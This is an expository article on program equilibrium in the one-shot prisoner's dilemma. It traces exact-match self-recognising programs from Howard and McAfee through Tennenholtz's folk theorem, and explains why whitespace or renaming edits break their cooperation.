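# Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, and why that cooperation is fragile

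## The prisoner's dilemma played by programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other players' programs as input and outputs an action, and the actions together determine the payoffs. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, largely because they allow self-interested players to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, which ordinary game theory rules out. One of the simplest programs to achieve this is the exact-match program, which cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own, character for character, and defects otherwise.

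### The one-shot game

Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, discovered the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it (Hofstadter, 1983, *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*). Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from Howard (1988), *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each cell lists Row's payoff first, then Column's.

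| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets one more by defecting either way, so Row can choose to defect without predicting what Column will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

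Howard regards dominance as the most powerful of three arguments for defecting. Another is caution, since defection guarantees at least 1 while cooperation can yield 0. The third is that mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by switching alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can move from 2 to 3 by defecting. The lopsided outcomes are not equilibria because the exploited cooperator can move from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is one because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Randomising between the two actions adds no other equilibrium, because shifting any probability from cooperation to defection raises a player's payoff. The definition tests only strategies that the players already hold. It does not explain how they came to hold them, which will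 matter for programs that must match character by character.

Only the order of the payoffs matters. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) ranks them from highest to lowest as defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector. In the paper's example, two programmers each decide whether to open private disk space to public use, and each does best if only the other one shares.

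Repeating the game can make cooperation an equilibrium when the number of rounds is uncertain, but if both players know the number, every Nash equilibrium still has them defecting in every round, as Howard notes. In a single round, players have no history to learn from and no later chance to punish defection. Anatol Rapoport argued in 1966 that cooperation could be rational even in a single round. He reasoned that two perfectly rational players in the same position must reach the same conclusion, so they can only both receive 2 or both receive 1, and they should choose the first. Howard found the argument unusual and did not want to discuss the questions of free will and backward causation that it raises. Replacing the players with programs gave a model in which "the other player is just like me" has a definite meaning.

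### Submitting programs instead of actions

In a two-player program game, player 1 submits a program A and player 2 submits a program B. Neither player sees the other's program before submitting. A computer then runs A with the text of B as input, and runs B with the text of A as input. A(B) denotes the action that A outputs when given the text of B. The players receive the payoffs listed in the payoff table for the actions A(B) and B(A).

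The two simplest programs ignore their input, and each contains a single instruction, either to cooperate or to defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls them CooperateBot and DefectBot. If player 1 submits CooperateBot and player 2 submits DefectBot, player 1 earns 0 and player 2 earns 3. Two CooperateBots earn 2 each, and two DefectBots earn 1 each. If players could submit only these two programs, the program game would be the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with the moves renamed.

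The argument for defecting compared Row's two actions while holding Column's action fixed. Row can't hold Column's action fixed when choosing a program that Column's program will read, because Column's program may respond differently to different programs. The always-defect program therefore no longer dominates every other program, although defection still dominates cooperation as an action.

Tennenholtz called a set of programs a program equilibrium if no single player gains by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. Two programs that always defect form such an equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 1 against an opponent that always defects. Mutual defection, the bad outcome of the original game, is therefore still an equilibrium, and the program game is interesting because of the other equilibria it adds.

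*Observable Strategies* (Wärneryd, 2009) shows that simply letting players observe each other's strategies is incoherent, which is a reason to use programs instead. The philosopher David Gauthier had proposed that people choose between two publicly visible dispositions. One cooperates with others of its own kind and defects otherwise, and the other always defects. Wärneryd objects that this leaves out other dispositions, such as one that cooperates with both of Gauthier's types and one that defects against the first and cooperates with the second. Adding these makes four dispositions, and Gauthier's original two do not specify what to do against the new ones.

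Adding strategies to the list never completes it. If S contained every possible rule that assigns an action to each member of S, it would include the rule that does, against each strategy s in S, the opposite of what s does against itself. But this rule differs from every s in its response to s, so it can't be in S. Wärneryd concludes that no game can have perfectly observable strategies and also allow all logically possible ones.

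Programs avoid the contradiction because a programming language fixes the set of permitted texts in advance. Every program can read every text, but many rules for responding to texts can't be written as programs. A program for the troublesome rule would run the opponent on the opponent's own text and then reverse the result. Given a copy of itself, it would never finish, because it would have to finish running itself before it could reverse the result.

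### Why programs must halt

A program that runs forever outputs no action, so the payoff table cannot give either player a payoff. This can happen with quite natural programs. The obvious way to use an opponent's text is to simulate the opponent and see what it does before choosing a response. Suppose the two players submit programs A and B, which both do this. A starts by running B on the text of A. The simulated B starts by running A on the text of B, which starts by running B again, and so on without end. Either program would halt at once against a program that always defects. Because the loop comes from the pairing, testing one program against easy opponents will not reveal it.

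In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), the economist Ken Binmore treats players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each one simulates the others' reasoning to choose well. Cubitt and Sugden report in *Common reasoning in games* (2014) that Binmore took this regress to show that perfect rationality is unattainable.

Those who wanted a playable game changed the rules instead, and they did so in different ways:

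- Howard requires every program to answer within a fixed time or a fixed number of steps.
- Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, gives each player a default action, which applies if the program never halts or outputs something that is not an action.
- Tennenholtz uses a small language without loops, in which every program halts. A player who submits a malformed program receives a very low payoff.

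None of these rules is uniquely right. Rubinstein calls the default action an arbitrary assumption and shows that it can affect results. In a coordination game called the Battle of the Sexes, some defaults allow a machine that always makes the best reply to its opponent's action, and others rule it out. The choice of default hardly matters for the exact-match program, because comparing two finite texts always ends.

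### The exact-match rule

Howard noticed something odd about simulation in the prisoner's dilemma. Even a perfect forecast of the opponent's action would be useless, since defection is the better reply to either action. The opponent's text is useful for a different purpose, which is to recognise what kind of program the opponent is. The exact-match program does only this:

`if opponent_text == my_text then cooperate else defect`

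The program needs access to its own text, which either the programming language or a construction inside the program can supply. It never runs the opponent, so no regress arises. Adding it to the two plain programs gives these payoffs:

| Row's program | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against exact-match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Always-defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
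| **Exact-match** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The bottom two rows differ only in the last cell. The exact-match program does the same as the always-defect program against either plain program, including earning 3 against an unconditional cooperator, but it earns 2 against its own copy. Two copies are in equilibrium because a player who submits any other text faces defection and earns at most 1.

Rubinstein compares this rule with two more familiar reasons for cooperating. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates" is not an algorithm, because when both players follow it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the rule. "I cooperate because otherwise my opponent will defect" requires each player to know the opponent's intentions, which depend on the player's own action. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" avoids both problems, provided that a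 program can check what "like me" means, and a program can check whether two texts are identical.

Exact matching is also a very demanding standard. Howard pointed out in the same article that anyone can copy the program, insert extra spaces in one line, and so produce a second program that recognises its own copies and defects against the original. If one player submits the original and the other submits the respaced version, both programs defect and the players get 1 each instead of 2, even though their aims haven't changed. A very short argument shows that exact matching makes cooperation an equilibrium, yet a single extra space can undo that cooperation. Neither player has a reason to depart from a shared text in equilibrium, but the players still need a way to arrive at the same text.

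### Who proposed it, and under what names

The earliest known version is "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions", an unpublished 1984 paper by the economist Preston McAfee, then at the University of Western Ontario. Barasz and colleagues report that McAfee, like Howard, gave an algorithm that always returns an answer, cooperates when it faces itself, and never cooperates with an opponent that defects. Wärneryd credits McAfee, Binmore, Luca Anderlini and David Canning with introducing games between Turing machines that read each other's descriptions before play.

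Howard came to the idea through Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a text and can be decoded to recover it, so a player who sees the opponent's number can work out the opponent's whole program. According to Barasz and colleagues, Binmore's own analysis dismissed cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

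Howard turned the suggestion into an imaginary tournament of masked players, who cannot recognise one another as individuals but can read one another's programs. Players with the same program are of the same type, and any data a program stores counts as part of it. Howard named the exact-match strategy MIRROR and printed a working version in BASIC. According to a note at the end of the article, Howard learned just before printing that McAfee had independently established the result and its application to the prisoner's dilemma. Binmore's 1987 article had already listed McAfee's paper among its references.

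A decade later Rubinstein put the construction into a textbook, following Howard's presentation and also citing McAfee. The reference list of Tennenholtz's 2004 paper includes neither the 1984 paper nor the 1988 article, though the text briefly mentions "Howard and Danielson" for work on conditional moves. Tennenholtz started instead from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The paper introduced the term "program equilibrium" and extended the method from the prisoner's dilemma to games with any number of players.

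The program has several names. In *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, Nakayama calls Howard's version the self-recognizing program and generalises it to one that also recognises similar programs. Barasz and colleagues call the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself.

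## How a program recognises its own text, and why two copies are in equilibrium

An exact-match program has to compare the opponent's text with its own, but in the games that Howard and Rubinstein describe, each program receives only the opponent's text. Nakayama points out that no program gets its own Gödel number separately, so it is not obvious that a program can recognise itself.

### Why a program can't simply store its own text

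A program cannot recognise its own text by comparing the opponent's text with a complete copy stored inside itself, because no finite text can contain a complete copy of itself and anything else. If the program is 500 characters long, the copy takes up all 500, which leaves no room for the instruction that makes the comparison. Adding the instruction lengthens the program, and the stored copy is then too short.

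A program can check whether another text is identical to its own without storing its whole text. A stored passage about half as long as the program is enough if the program uses it twice.

### Howard's algorithm, in English and in BASIC

Howard first wrote the algorithm in plain English, as a passage of instructions followed by the same passage in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the proposed algorithm begins with the quoted passage, and that the remainder is the same passage in quotation marks. If both checks succeed, the verdict is "same algorithm", and otherwise "different algorithm". The passage ends with a statement that the quoted passage follows.

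If the proposed algorithm is an exact copy, it consists of T followed by T in quotation marks, so it passes both checks. No other text can pass, because the two checks together determine every character. The quotation contains T but not the quotation itself, so the program doesn't have to contain a complete copy of itself.

Howard's BASIC program works the same way. It has 37 lines, numbered in tens from 10 to 370. Lines 10 to 180 hold 18 instructions. Lines 190 to 360 repeat these instructions, each after the word DATA, which makes BASIC store the rest of the line instead of carrying it out. Line 370 contains only the word END.

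The program reads the opponent's text one line at a time. For each line it takes the next stored item, builds the line that a copy of itself would have at that point, and compares the two. It goes through the stored list twice. On the first pass it puts a line number in front of each item, which reproduces the instructions in lines 10 to 180. It then returns to the top of the list and puts both a line number and the word DATA in front of each item, which reproduces lines 190 to 360. Three of the 18 items show the pattern:

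| Stored item | Line built on the first pass | Line built on the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| `linenum = 0` | `10 linenum = 0` | `190 DATA linenum = 0` |
| `RESTORE` | `50 RESTORE` | `230 DATA RESTORE` |
| `STOP` | `180 STOP` | `360 DATA STOP` |

The program ends a pass when it reaches the item `STOP`, which marks the end of the list. After the second pass it checks that the opponent's next line is line 370 with the word END. If all 37 lines match, it prints "Same Program". At the first mismatch it prints "Different Program" and stops. To make this recogniser play the prisoner's dilemma, a programmer replaces the two messages with cooperation and defection, both in the instructions and in the DATA lines that describe them.

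### Rubinstein's four commands

Rubinstein describes a version for a Turing machine, which has a tape of cells as its memory. The machine has four commands:

1. Write a passage on the tape. The passage consists of commands 2, 3 and 4.
2. Check that the opponent has four commands and that the last three match the passage on the tape.
3. Check that the opponent's first command is an instruction to write that same passage.
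4. Print C, for cooperate, if both checks succeed, and D, for defect, otherwise.

The passage on the tape serves the same purpose as Howard's DATA lines. Command 2 uses it as a model for the opponent's last three commands, and command 3 uses it as a model for what the opponent's first command should write.

The printed book contains a small slip, though a reader can still understand the construction. In the passage that goes on the tape, command 3 quotes the start of command 1 as "Write this on the tape", but the actual command 3 quotes it as "Write this text on the tape". A machine that followed the printed wording literally would compare its copy's third command with the tape, find the extra word, fail to recognise the copy, and print D.

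Rubinstein also gives a one-sentence version of the form "X is X". X contains the instruction to print C if a condition holds and D otherwise, and it ends by referring to the input before and after the third "is". The rest of the sentence, "is X", completes the condition by requiring both parts of the input to be X. Because X contains the word "is" twice, the third "is" in the full sentence joins the two halves.

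### The recursion theorem

These constructions are examples of the second recursion theorem, which the American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. The theorem applies to any procedure that takes two inputs, here a program's own text and its opponent's text. It guarantees that some program takes only the opponent's text and behaves exactly as the procedure would when given both that text and the program's own.

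For any computable function F of two inputs, there is a program E such that E(x) = F(E, x) for every x. If F gives no answer on (E, x), then E gives none on x. To get an exact-match program, let F(p, x) be "cooperate" if p and x are identical and "defect" otherwise. Then E cooperates exactly when its input is its own text.

The proof uses a stored passage twice, as Howard's program does:

1. For any two-input program p, let D(p) be the one-input program that stores a copy of p and runs p with that copy as its first input. Turning the text of p into the text of D(p) is a mechanical task.
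2. Write a two-input program q. Given p and x, it works out the text of D(p) and then computes F(D(p), x).
3. Let E be D(q). Given x, E runs q on the text of q and x.
4. By step 2, the result is F(D(q), x). Since D(q) is E, this is F(E, x).

Nakayama adds that every such F has infinitely many programs E that satisfy the equation. For example, one can add idle instructions to q before carrying out step 3. With exact matching, there are therefore infinitely many self-recognising programs, each with its own text, and each defects against all the others. The theorem guarantees that players can find a suitable text, but it doesn't specify which one.

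A quine is a program that prints its own text. Barasz and colleagues use "quining" informally for the whole technique, which works in any language that can store and manipulate text as freely as a general-purpose language can.

### Built-in self-reference

Tennenholtz needs no quotation, because the programming language supplies the reference. In it, MY PROGRAM stands for the text in which the expression appears, and P1 and P2 stand for the texts that players 1 and 2 submitted. The program for the prisoner's dilemma is:

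`IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0); ELSE DO(0,1); STOP;`

The numbers after DO are the probabilities of cooperating and defecting, so DO(1,0) always cooperates and DO(0,1) always defects. This program doesn't need to use MY PROGRAM, because either P1 or P2 is always its own text. The comparison is also symmetric, so both players can submit exactly the same line. A program that checked only player 2's text would check its opponent's text when player 1 submitted it and its own text when player 2 did.

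Quoted self-reference would be impossible in this language, because its variables hold actions rather than texts and its conditions can only test whether two things are equal. A program can't read any line of another program or assemble a text to compare with it. It can learn about the other programs only by testing which of the submitted texts are identical.

The equilibria are the same whichever method a game uses. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives programs direct access to their own source code for convenience, and notes that programs able to reproduce their own code would give all the same results. In practice, the methods differ when a programmer edits the code. Each instruction appears twice in Howard's program, so the programmer must change both copies, whereas MY PROGRAM in Tennenholtz's language automatically refers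 to the current text.

### Why two copies are in equilibrium

Tennenholtz proves in Theorem 1 that the one-shot prisoner's dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. If one player submits the exact-match program M and the other switches from M to a different text Q, M defects. The player who switched then earns 0 if Q cooperates, 1 if Q defects, and something in between if Q randomises. Switching therefore earns at most 1, while each player earns 2 if both submit M.

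This holds however Q works. M would still defect even if Q simulated it perfectly or proved theorems about it. The argument also holds for programs that fail to halt, provided that the rules of the game don't reward them for it.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, state that in any prisoner's dilemma, a player who deviates earns at most the mutual-defection payoff, which is lower than the mutual-cooperation payoff. Two copies of M would still be in equilibrium if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 1,000 instead of 3, because a deviator never meets a cooperator. In a repeated game, a player can usually take the high payoff once before the other player can punish, but M responds in the same round because it reads the opponent's text before it acts.

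### Strictness and small edits

A Nash equilibrium is strict if every switch by a single player lowers that player's payoff. Two copies of M form a strict equilibrium, since switching to any other text reduces a player's payoff from 2 to at most 1. Two always-defect programs form an equilibrium that is not strict, because a player who switches to M, or to any other text that defects against an always-defect program, still earns 1.

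Strictness usually counts in an equilibrium's favour, because players can't drift away from it without a loss. In a program game, it also has a cost. Consider any text that doesn't randomise and that cooperates with its own copy, and suppose that both players submit it. There are two cases:

- If the text also cooperates with some other text Q, a player who switches to Q earns 2 when Q cooperates and 3 when Q defects. The switch costs nothing, so the pair is not a strict equilibrium.
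- If the text defects against every other text, a player who switches earns at most 1. The pair is a strict equilibrium.

Two copies of a cooperating text are in strict equilibrium if and only if the text is an exact-match program. Suppose the text also cooperated with a version of itself that had one extra space. A player could then switch to that version without losing anything, so the equilibrium would not be strict. The two copies could still be in equilibrium, but the players would have no incentive to keep to one exact text.

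Strictness and intolerance of small edits are thus the same property. M defects against any opponent whose text isn't M, so the loss of at least 1 that deters a player from submitting an always-defect program also falls on a player who adds a space.

### Why no opponent can exploit it

The equilibrium argument identifies the best reply to a player who submits M. A player may also want to know how badly M can do against an unknown opponent. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if no opponent defects against it while it cooperates. M is unexploitable because it cooperates only with an opponent whose text is M, and that opponent, reading the same text, also cooperates. M therefore never earns 0.

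A player who submits M earns at least 1 whatever the opponent submits, the same guarantee that the always-defect program offers. M's players come out ahead in Howard's imaginary tournament because copies of M cooperate with each other. But earning more than 1 depends on the opponent. The player earns 2 if the opponent also submits M, and 3 if the opponent submits a different program that cooperates with M, because M defects against it.

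Howard compares M with the green-beard effect from evolutionary biology. A single gene might give its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and make them altruistic towards others with the label. Such a gene is vulnerable to a mutant that produces the beard without the altruism. Wärneryd makes the same point about people. If every conditional cooperator had a green beard, green-bearded defectors would have an advantage.

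A program has the same weakness if it cooperates with every opponent whose text contains the comment "I am a cooperator". An opponent can include the comment and defect anyway, earning 3 and leaving the first program with 0. No opponent can do this to M, because the label that M checks is the opponent's entire text, including the instruction to cooperate. Howard calls this the extreme case, in which the label is the gene itself. A mutant can't change the behaviour without changing the label, but changing only the spacing also changes the label, so M does not cooperate with a mutant that behaves identically but is spaced differently.

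Howard also distinguishes this kind of cooperation from cooperation between relatives. Relatives share genes, and a shared gene benefits from the payoffs of both. Adding the two players' standard payoffs gives the shared gene 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does, and 2 if neither does. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma. Players who submit M still care only about their own payoffs, and each would prefer to defect against a cooperator if that were possible. (Whether two copies of one program really count as two players is a separate objection.)

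Howard notes that a small modification to the method yields two different programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other although neither recognises itself. Howard offers this pair as a model of symbiosis, the cooperation of unrelated organisms. Like two copies of M, P and Q are in a strict equilibrium because each program defects against everything except one particular text. Two players who submitted P would both defect.

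### From the prisoner's dilemma to other games

Programs that recognise each other can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Rubinstein states that when players submit machines to play a two-player game, every enforceable outcome is an equilibrium outcome. An outcome is enforceable if each player has a punishing action that leaves the other no better off than the outcome does, whatever the other does. Each player's machine takes the agreed action if it recognises the machine that the other player is supposed to submit, and takes the punishing action otherwise.

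Tennenholtz's Theorem 2 extends this to any number of players and to randomised actions. It relies on two definitions:

- A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the other players can force that player to accept. The others choose their actions, randomising independently if they wish, to keep the player's payoff as low as possible, and the player makes the best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a defector does best to defect and gets 1, so the minimax payoff is 1.
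- A list of payoffs, one for each player, is individually rational if everyone gets at least their minimax payoff. It is feasible if the players can produce it on average by choosing actions, again with independent randomisation.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate the theorem to say that payoffs are achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if they are feasible and individually rational. Game theorists call such results folk theorems. In repeated games, folk theorems rely on punishment in later rounds, but here the game has only one round, so the punishment happens in that round.

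All players submit the same program. It contains a table with every player's part in the agreed outcome and every player's part in punishing each of the others. With n players the table has n² entries. The program then carries out the following steps:

```
for each player k except the one I act for:
    if player k's text differs from my text:
        take my part in punishing player k, and stop
take my part in the agreed outcome, and stop
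```

Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so the actual program writes out one check for each player. The expression MY INDEX gives the number of the player who submitted the text. The program uses it to skip its own position in the checks and to find the right entry in the table. Players 1 and 2 can therefore submit the same text and still act differently.

A three-player game from Cooper and colleagues shows why the program needs a separate punishment for each player. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which adds 3 to everyone's payoff, or defect, which adds 8 to only their own. Player 1 can leave the payoffs unchanged, move 3 from player 2 to player 3, or move 3 from player 3 to player 2. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 leaves the payoffs unchanged, everyone gets 6. If player 2 defects and nobody responds, player 2 gets 11.

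Suppose that player 2 submits a different text, while players 1 and 3 submit Tennenholtz's program. Player 1's program detects the mismatch and moves 3 from player 2 to player 3. Player 3's program also detects it and defects, which withholds the 3 that player 2 would otherwise receive. Player 2's best reply is to defect, for a payoff of 8 − 3 = 5. This is less than the 6 from submitting Tennenholtz's program, so player 2 doesn't gain by switching. If player 1 had moved the 3 in the other direction, player 2 would have received 11 and gained from the switch. Since the program responds only to the text, a typing error by player 2 would trigger the same punishment, with payoffs of 0, 5 and 11 for players 1, 2 and 3.

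The general proof works the same way. If everyone submits the program, all checks succeed and the players get the agreed outcome. If one player submits a different text, all the others play their parts in that player's minimax punishment, so the deviator gets at most the minimax payoff. The agreed outcome gives each player at least that much, so no player gains by deviating alone. The theorem doesn't cover two players who deviate together, in which case each remaining program punishes whichever of them comes first in its list of checks.

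No equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax payoff. Programs in Tennenholtz's language can test only whether texts are identical, so the other players' programs respond in the same way to every text that matches none of theirs. A player can choose one of these texts that makes the best reply to that response, which by definition earns at least the minimax payoff.

Theorem 2 supports very unequal outcomes as well as fair ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the players agree that player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability 3/4. Player 1 gets 1.5 on average and player 2 gets 2.25. Player 1 would prefer full mutual cooperation, but would get at most 1 by submitting any other text. The arrangement is therefore a program equilibrium, and so is the reverse arrangement, which favours player 1 and requires a different text.

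Tennenholtz's theorem requires players to randomise independently, which excludes some outcomes. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same action but disagree about which one. They get 2 and 1 if both choose a, 1 and 2 if both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ. Tossing one coin to decide between a and b would give each player 1.5 on average. If they randomise independently, their choices sometimes differ, and the highest equal payoff they can get is 0.75 each on average, so the theorem doesn't cover the outcome where each gets 1.5.

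Tennenholtz left the study of randomising over programs to later work. Wärneryd shows, in a related model, how such randomising can produce the missing coin toss. Each player picks one of two strategies at random, and each strategy's action depends on which strategy the other player picked. Every combination leads to one of the two coordinated outcomes, which are equally likely, so each player gets 1.5 on average. A player who uses any other strategy gets at most 1.

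## How an edit that seems irrelevant ends cooperation

The equilibria described so far all depend on a test for identical text. But programmers often add spaces, write comments and rename variables, and they expect the program to work as it did before. With an exact-match program, this expectation can fail in two different ways, depending on how the program refers to itself.

### Text, function computed and action

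Two programs can be the same in three respects:

- They have the same text if they consist of the same characters in the same order.
- They compute the same function if they take the same action against every possible opponent program.
- They take the same action in one match if both cooperate, or both defect, against one particular opponent.

Programs with the same text compute the same function, and programs that compute the same function take the same action in every match. Neither statement holds in reverse, as these pairs show (M is again the exact-match program):

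| Pair of programs | Same text? | Same function? | Same action against an always-defect program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of M | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An always-defect program with and without a comment | No | Yes | Yes |
| M and an always-defect program | No | No | Yes |
| An always-cooperate and an always-defect program | No | No | No |

In *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) distinguish a program's source text, which they treat as a string, from the program it defines. They criticise exact matching for demanding the same text when the same program would do, since many different texts can define one program.

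An edit is irrelevant, in the strict sense, if the edited program computes the same function as the original, and so responds to each opponent as the original would. But opponents in a program game read the program's text, so they may respond differently to the edited version.

Four everyday edits are irrelevant for any program that doesn't refer to its own text:

- **Adding a space.** Most languages ignore extra spaces between words, so an always-defect program with a wider gap still always defects.
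- **Adding a comment.** The computer skips comments when it runs the program.
- **Renaming a variable.** The program works as before if the new name replaces the old one everywhere and has no other use.
- **Reordering independent lines.** Two lines are independent if neither uses or changes anything that the other sets. For three players, the program in Tennenholtz's Theorem 2 opens with nine lines that each fill one entry in the table of actions. All 9! = 362,880 orders of these lines produce the same table.

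Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, disguised 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma by removing the comments and giving the strategies uninformative names. In the most heavily disguised version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. They then asked language models to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The most accurate model, o4-mini, predicted correctly for 87.6% of the original programs and 84.2% of the disguised ones. Such edits only slightly hinder a reader that follows what the code does, whereas an exact comparison would treat every disguised program as different from its original.

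### Built-in self-reference: the edit changes the function

Suppose both players plan to submit M, written in a language with built-in self-reference:

`if opponent_text == MY_PROGRAM then cooperate else defect`

Before submitting it, player 2 adds a second space after `then`. Call the result M′. The computer carries out the instructions in M′ just as it would those in M, except that `MY_PROGRAM` now stands for the text with the extra space. The match goes as follows:

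1. M compares the text of M′ with its own, finds an extra character, and defects.
2. M′ compares the text of M with its own, finds a character missing, and defects.
3. Each player gets 1 instead of 2.

M′ still works as an exact-match program. It cooperates with its own copies, and if both players had added the same space, both would have received 2. But M′ doesn't compute the same function as M. M cooperates with M and defects against M′, while M′ does the opposite. The extra space therefore changed the program's behavior, which it wouldn't do in almost any other program. Adding a comment, renaming a variable or reordering lines has the same effect, because each changes the text that `MY_PROGRAM` stands for.

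The edit looks irrelevant because changing the spacing doesn't change the rule that M and M′ both follow. Van der Hoek and colleagues write this rule as a function of two inputs, the program's own text and the opponent's text. But submitting a program fixes the first input, so the rule becomes "cooperate with M only" for M and "cooperate with M′ only" for M′.

In a podcast interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld describes two programs whose instructions themselves differ. One player writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". A logician would call the two instructions equivalent, but the programs defect against each other. Filan points out that they also behave differently, since each cooperates with an opponent that the other defects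 against.

Testing is unlikely to reveal the difference between M and M′, because they act differently only when the opponent is M or M′. A programmer who ran both against a million other programs would see both defect every time. The same test would not distinguish either of them from a program that always defects, which acts differently from M only when the opponent is M.

An exact-match program with built-in self-reference and a reformatted version of it share only the two-input rule, so they are not functionally identical in the strict sense. Critics of exact matching often blur this distinction. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls the exact-match program a poor citizen because it refuses to cooperate with an agent that is functionally identical but formatted differently. The practical complaint still stands, because two players who chose the same rule for the same purpose end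 up with 1 each.

One way to keep the everyday meaning of "irrelevant" is to compare programs only by how they act against opponents whose actions don't depend on how a program is spelled. M and M′ both defect against every such opponent, so they would count as the same. But this class of opponents is hard to define. Filan suggested calling a program impartial if it treats programs alike whenever they act identically against impartial programs, then noticed that this definition is recursive and would need some simple program as a starting point. Oesterheld replied that joint work with Cooper and Conitzer includes a recursive definition that tries to address some of these issues.

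In Tennenholtz's small language, every edit to the exact-match program M changes the function it computes. To compute the same function, a program with a different text would have to cooperate with M and defect against all other programs. No program in the language can do this, because it can test only whether the other program's text is identical to its own, so it must treat all programs with different texts the same way.

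### Quoted self-reference: the original exploits the edited program

Howard's BASIC program, which has no expression like `MY_PROGRAM`, recognises copies using its DATA lines. These lines store a description of its instructions, so editing the instructions does not necessarily change which programs it recognises as copies.

Suppose a player adds a second space to line 120, which reads `NEXT part`, and leaves line 300, where the stored description of that instruction sits, as it was. The instruction works as before. The edited program still uses the stored description to build the lines it expects from its opponent, and these are the 37 lines of the original program. The edited program therefore behaves as follows:

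- Given the original, it finds that all 37 lines match, and cooperates.
- Given a copy of itself, it finds that lines 10 to 110 match, reaches the extra space in line 120, and defects.
- Given anything else, it finds a mismatch and defects.

The original and edited programs both cooperate with the original and defect against everything else, including the edited version. They compute the same function, so this edit is irrelevant in the strict sense. It is also worse for the player who makes it than the edit under built-in self-reference. When the edited program meets the original, it cooperates, but the original defects because of the extra space. The player who submitted the edited program gets 0 and the other gets 3. If both players submit the edited program, both defect and each gets 1.

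A player could also make the opposite mistake and edit the stored description without touching the instruction. The general rule is that each version cooperates with only one text, in which both the instructions and the stored description agree with its own stored description. For a single extra space, this gives four versions and the following payoffs, with Row's payoff first:

| Row's version | Against original | Against instruction edited | Against description edited | Against both edited |
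|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Instruction edited** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Description edited** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **Both edited** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only the original and the version with both edits cooperate with their own copies. The version with only the description edited cooperates with a program that may not exist, and defects against the original.

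Howard's 1988 remark about extra spaces referred to the version with both edits, since the instructions for making it included changing the matching DATA statement. Howard foresaw a population split into many types, each cooperating only with its own kind, "although the differences between types are minute". Howard added that such divisions are familiar from the real world, and saw a problem in how to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without becoming exploitable.

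Fifteen of the program's 18 instructions contain a gap between words. For each, a programmer can either leave the spacing alone or widen one gap and make the same change in the DATA line. These choices produce 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs that a reader could hardly tell apart. Each cooperates with its own copies and defects against the other 32,767.

The position of the space matters too. According to a note to Howard's listing, BASIC strips leading blanks from DATA strings. If a programmer indents an instruction by one extra space and adds the same space at the start of the stored item, BASIC drops the stored space when reading it, and the program builds the original line without the extra space. Although the programmer changed both places, as Howard advised, the new program cooperates with the original and defects against its own copies.

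Renaming a variable is riskier than changing the spacing because it affects more lines. The variable `linenum` appears seven times in the instructions and seven times in the DATA lines. Software that renames variables normally leaves stored text alone, because changing it could alter what a program prints or saves. In Howard's program, it would change the name in the instructions but not in the DATA lines, producing the version that the original exploits.

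### Why every exact-match program has a duplicate that it exploits

The program with the edited instruction is an example of something more general. Nakayama proved that for every exact-match program x there is a different program z that cooperates with x and defects against everything else, including its own copies. The proof is short:

1. Many programs compute any given function, so there is a program z that computes the same function as x but has a different text.
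2. Since x cooperates with x, so does z.
3. Since z is not x, x defects against z.
4. Since x defects against z, and z takes the same actions as x, z defects against z.

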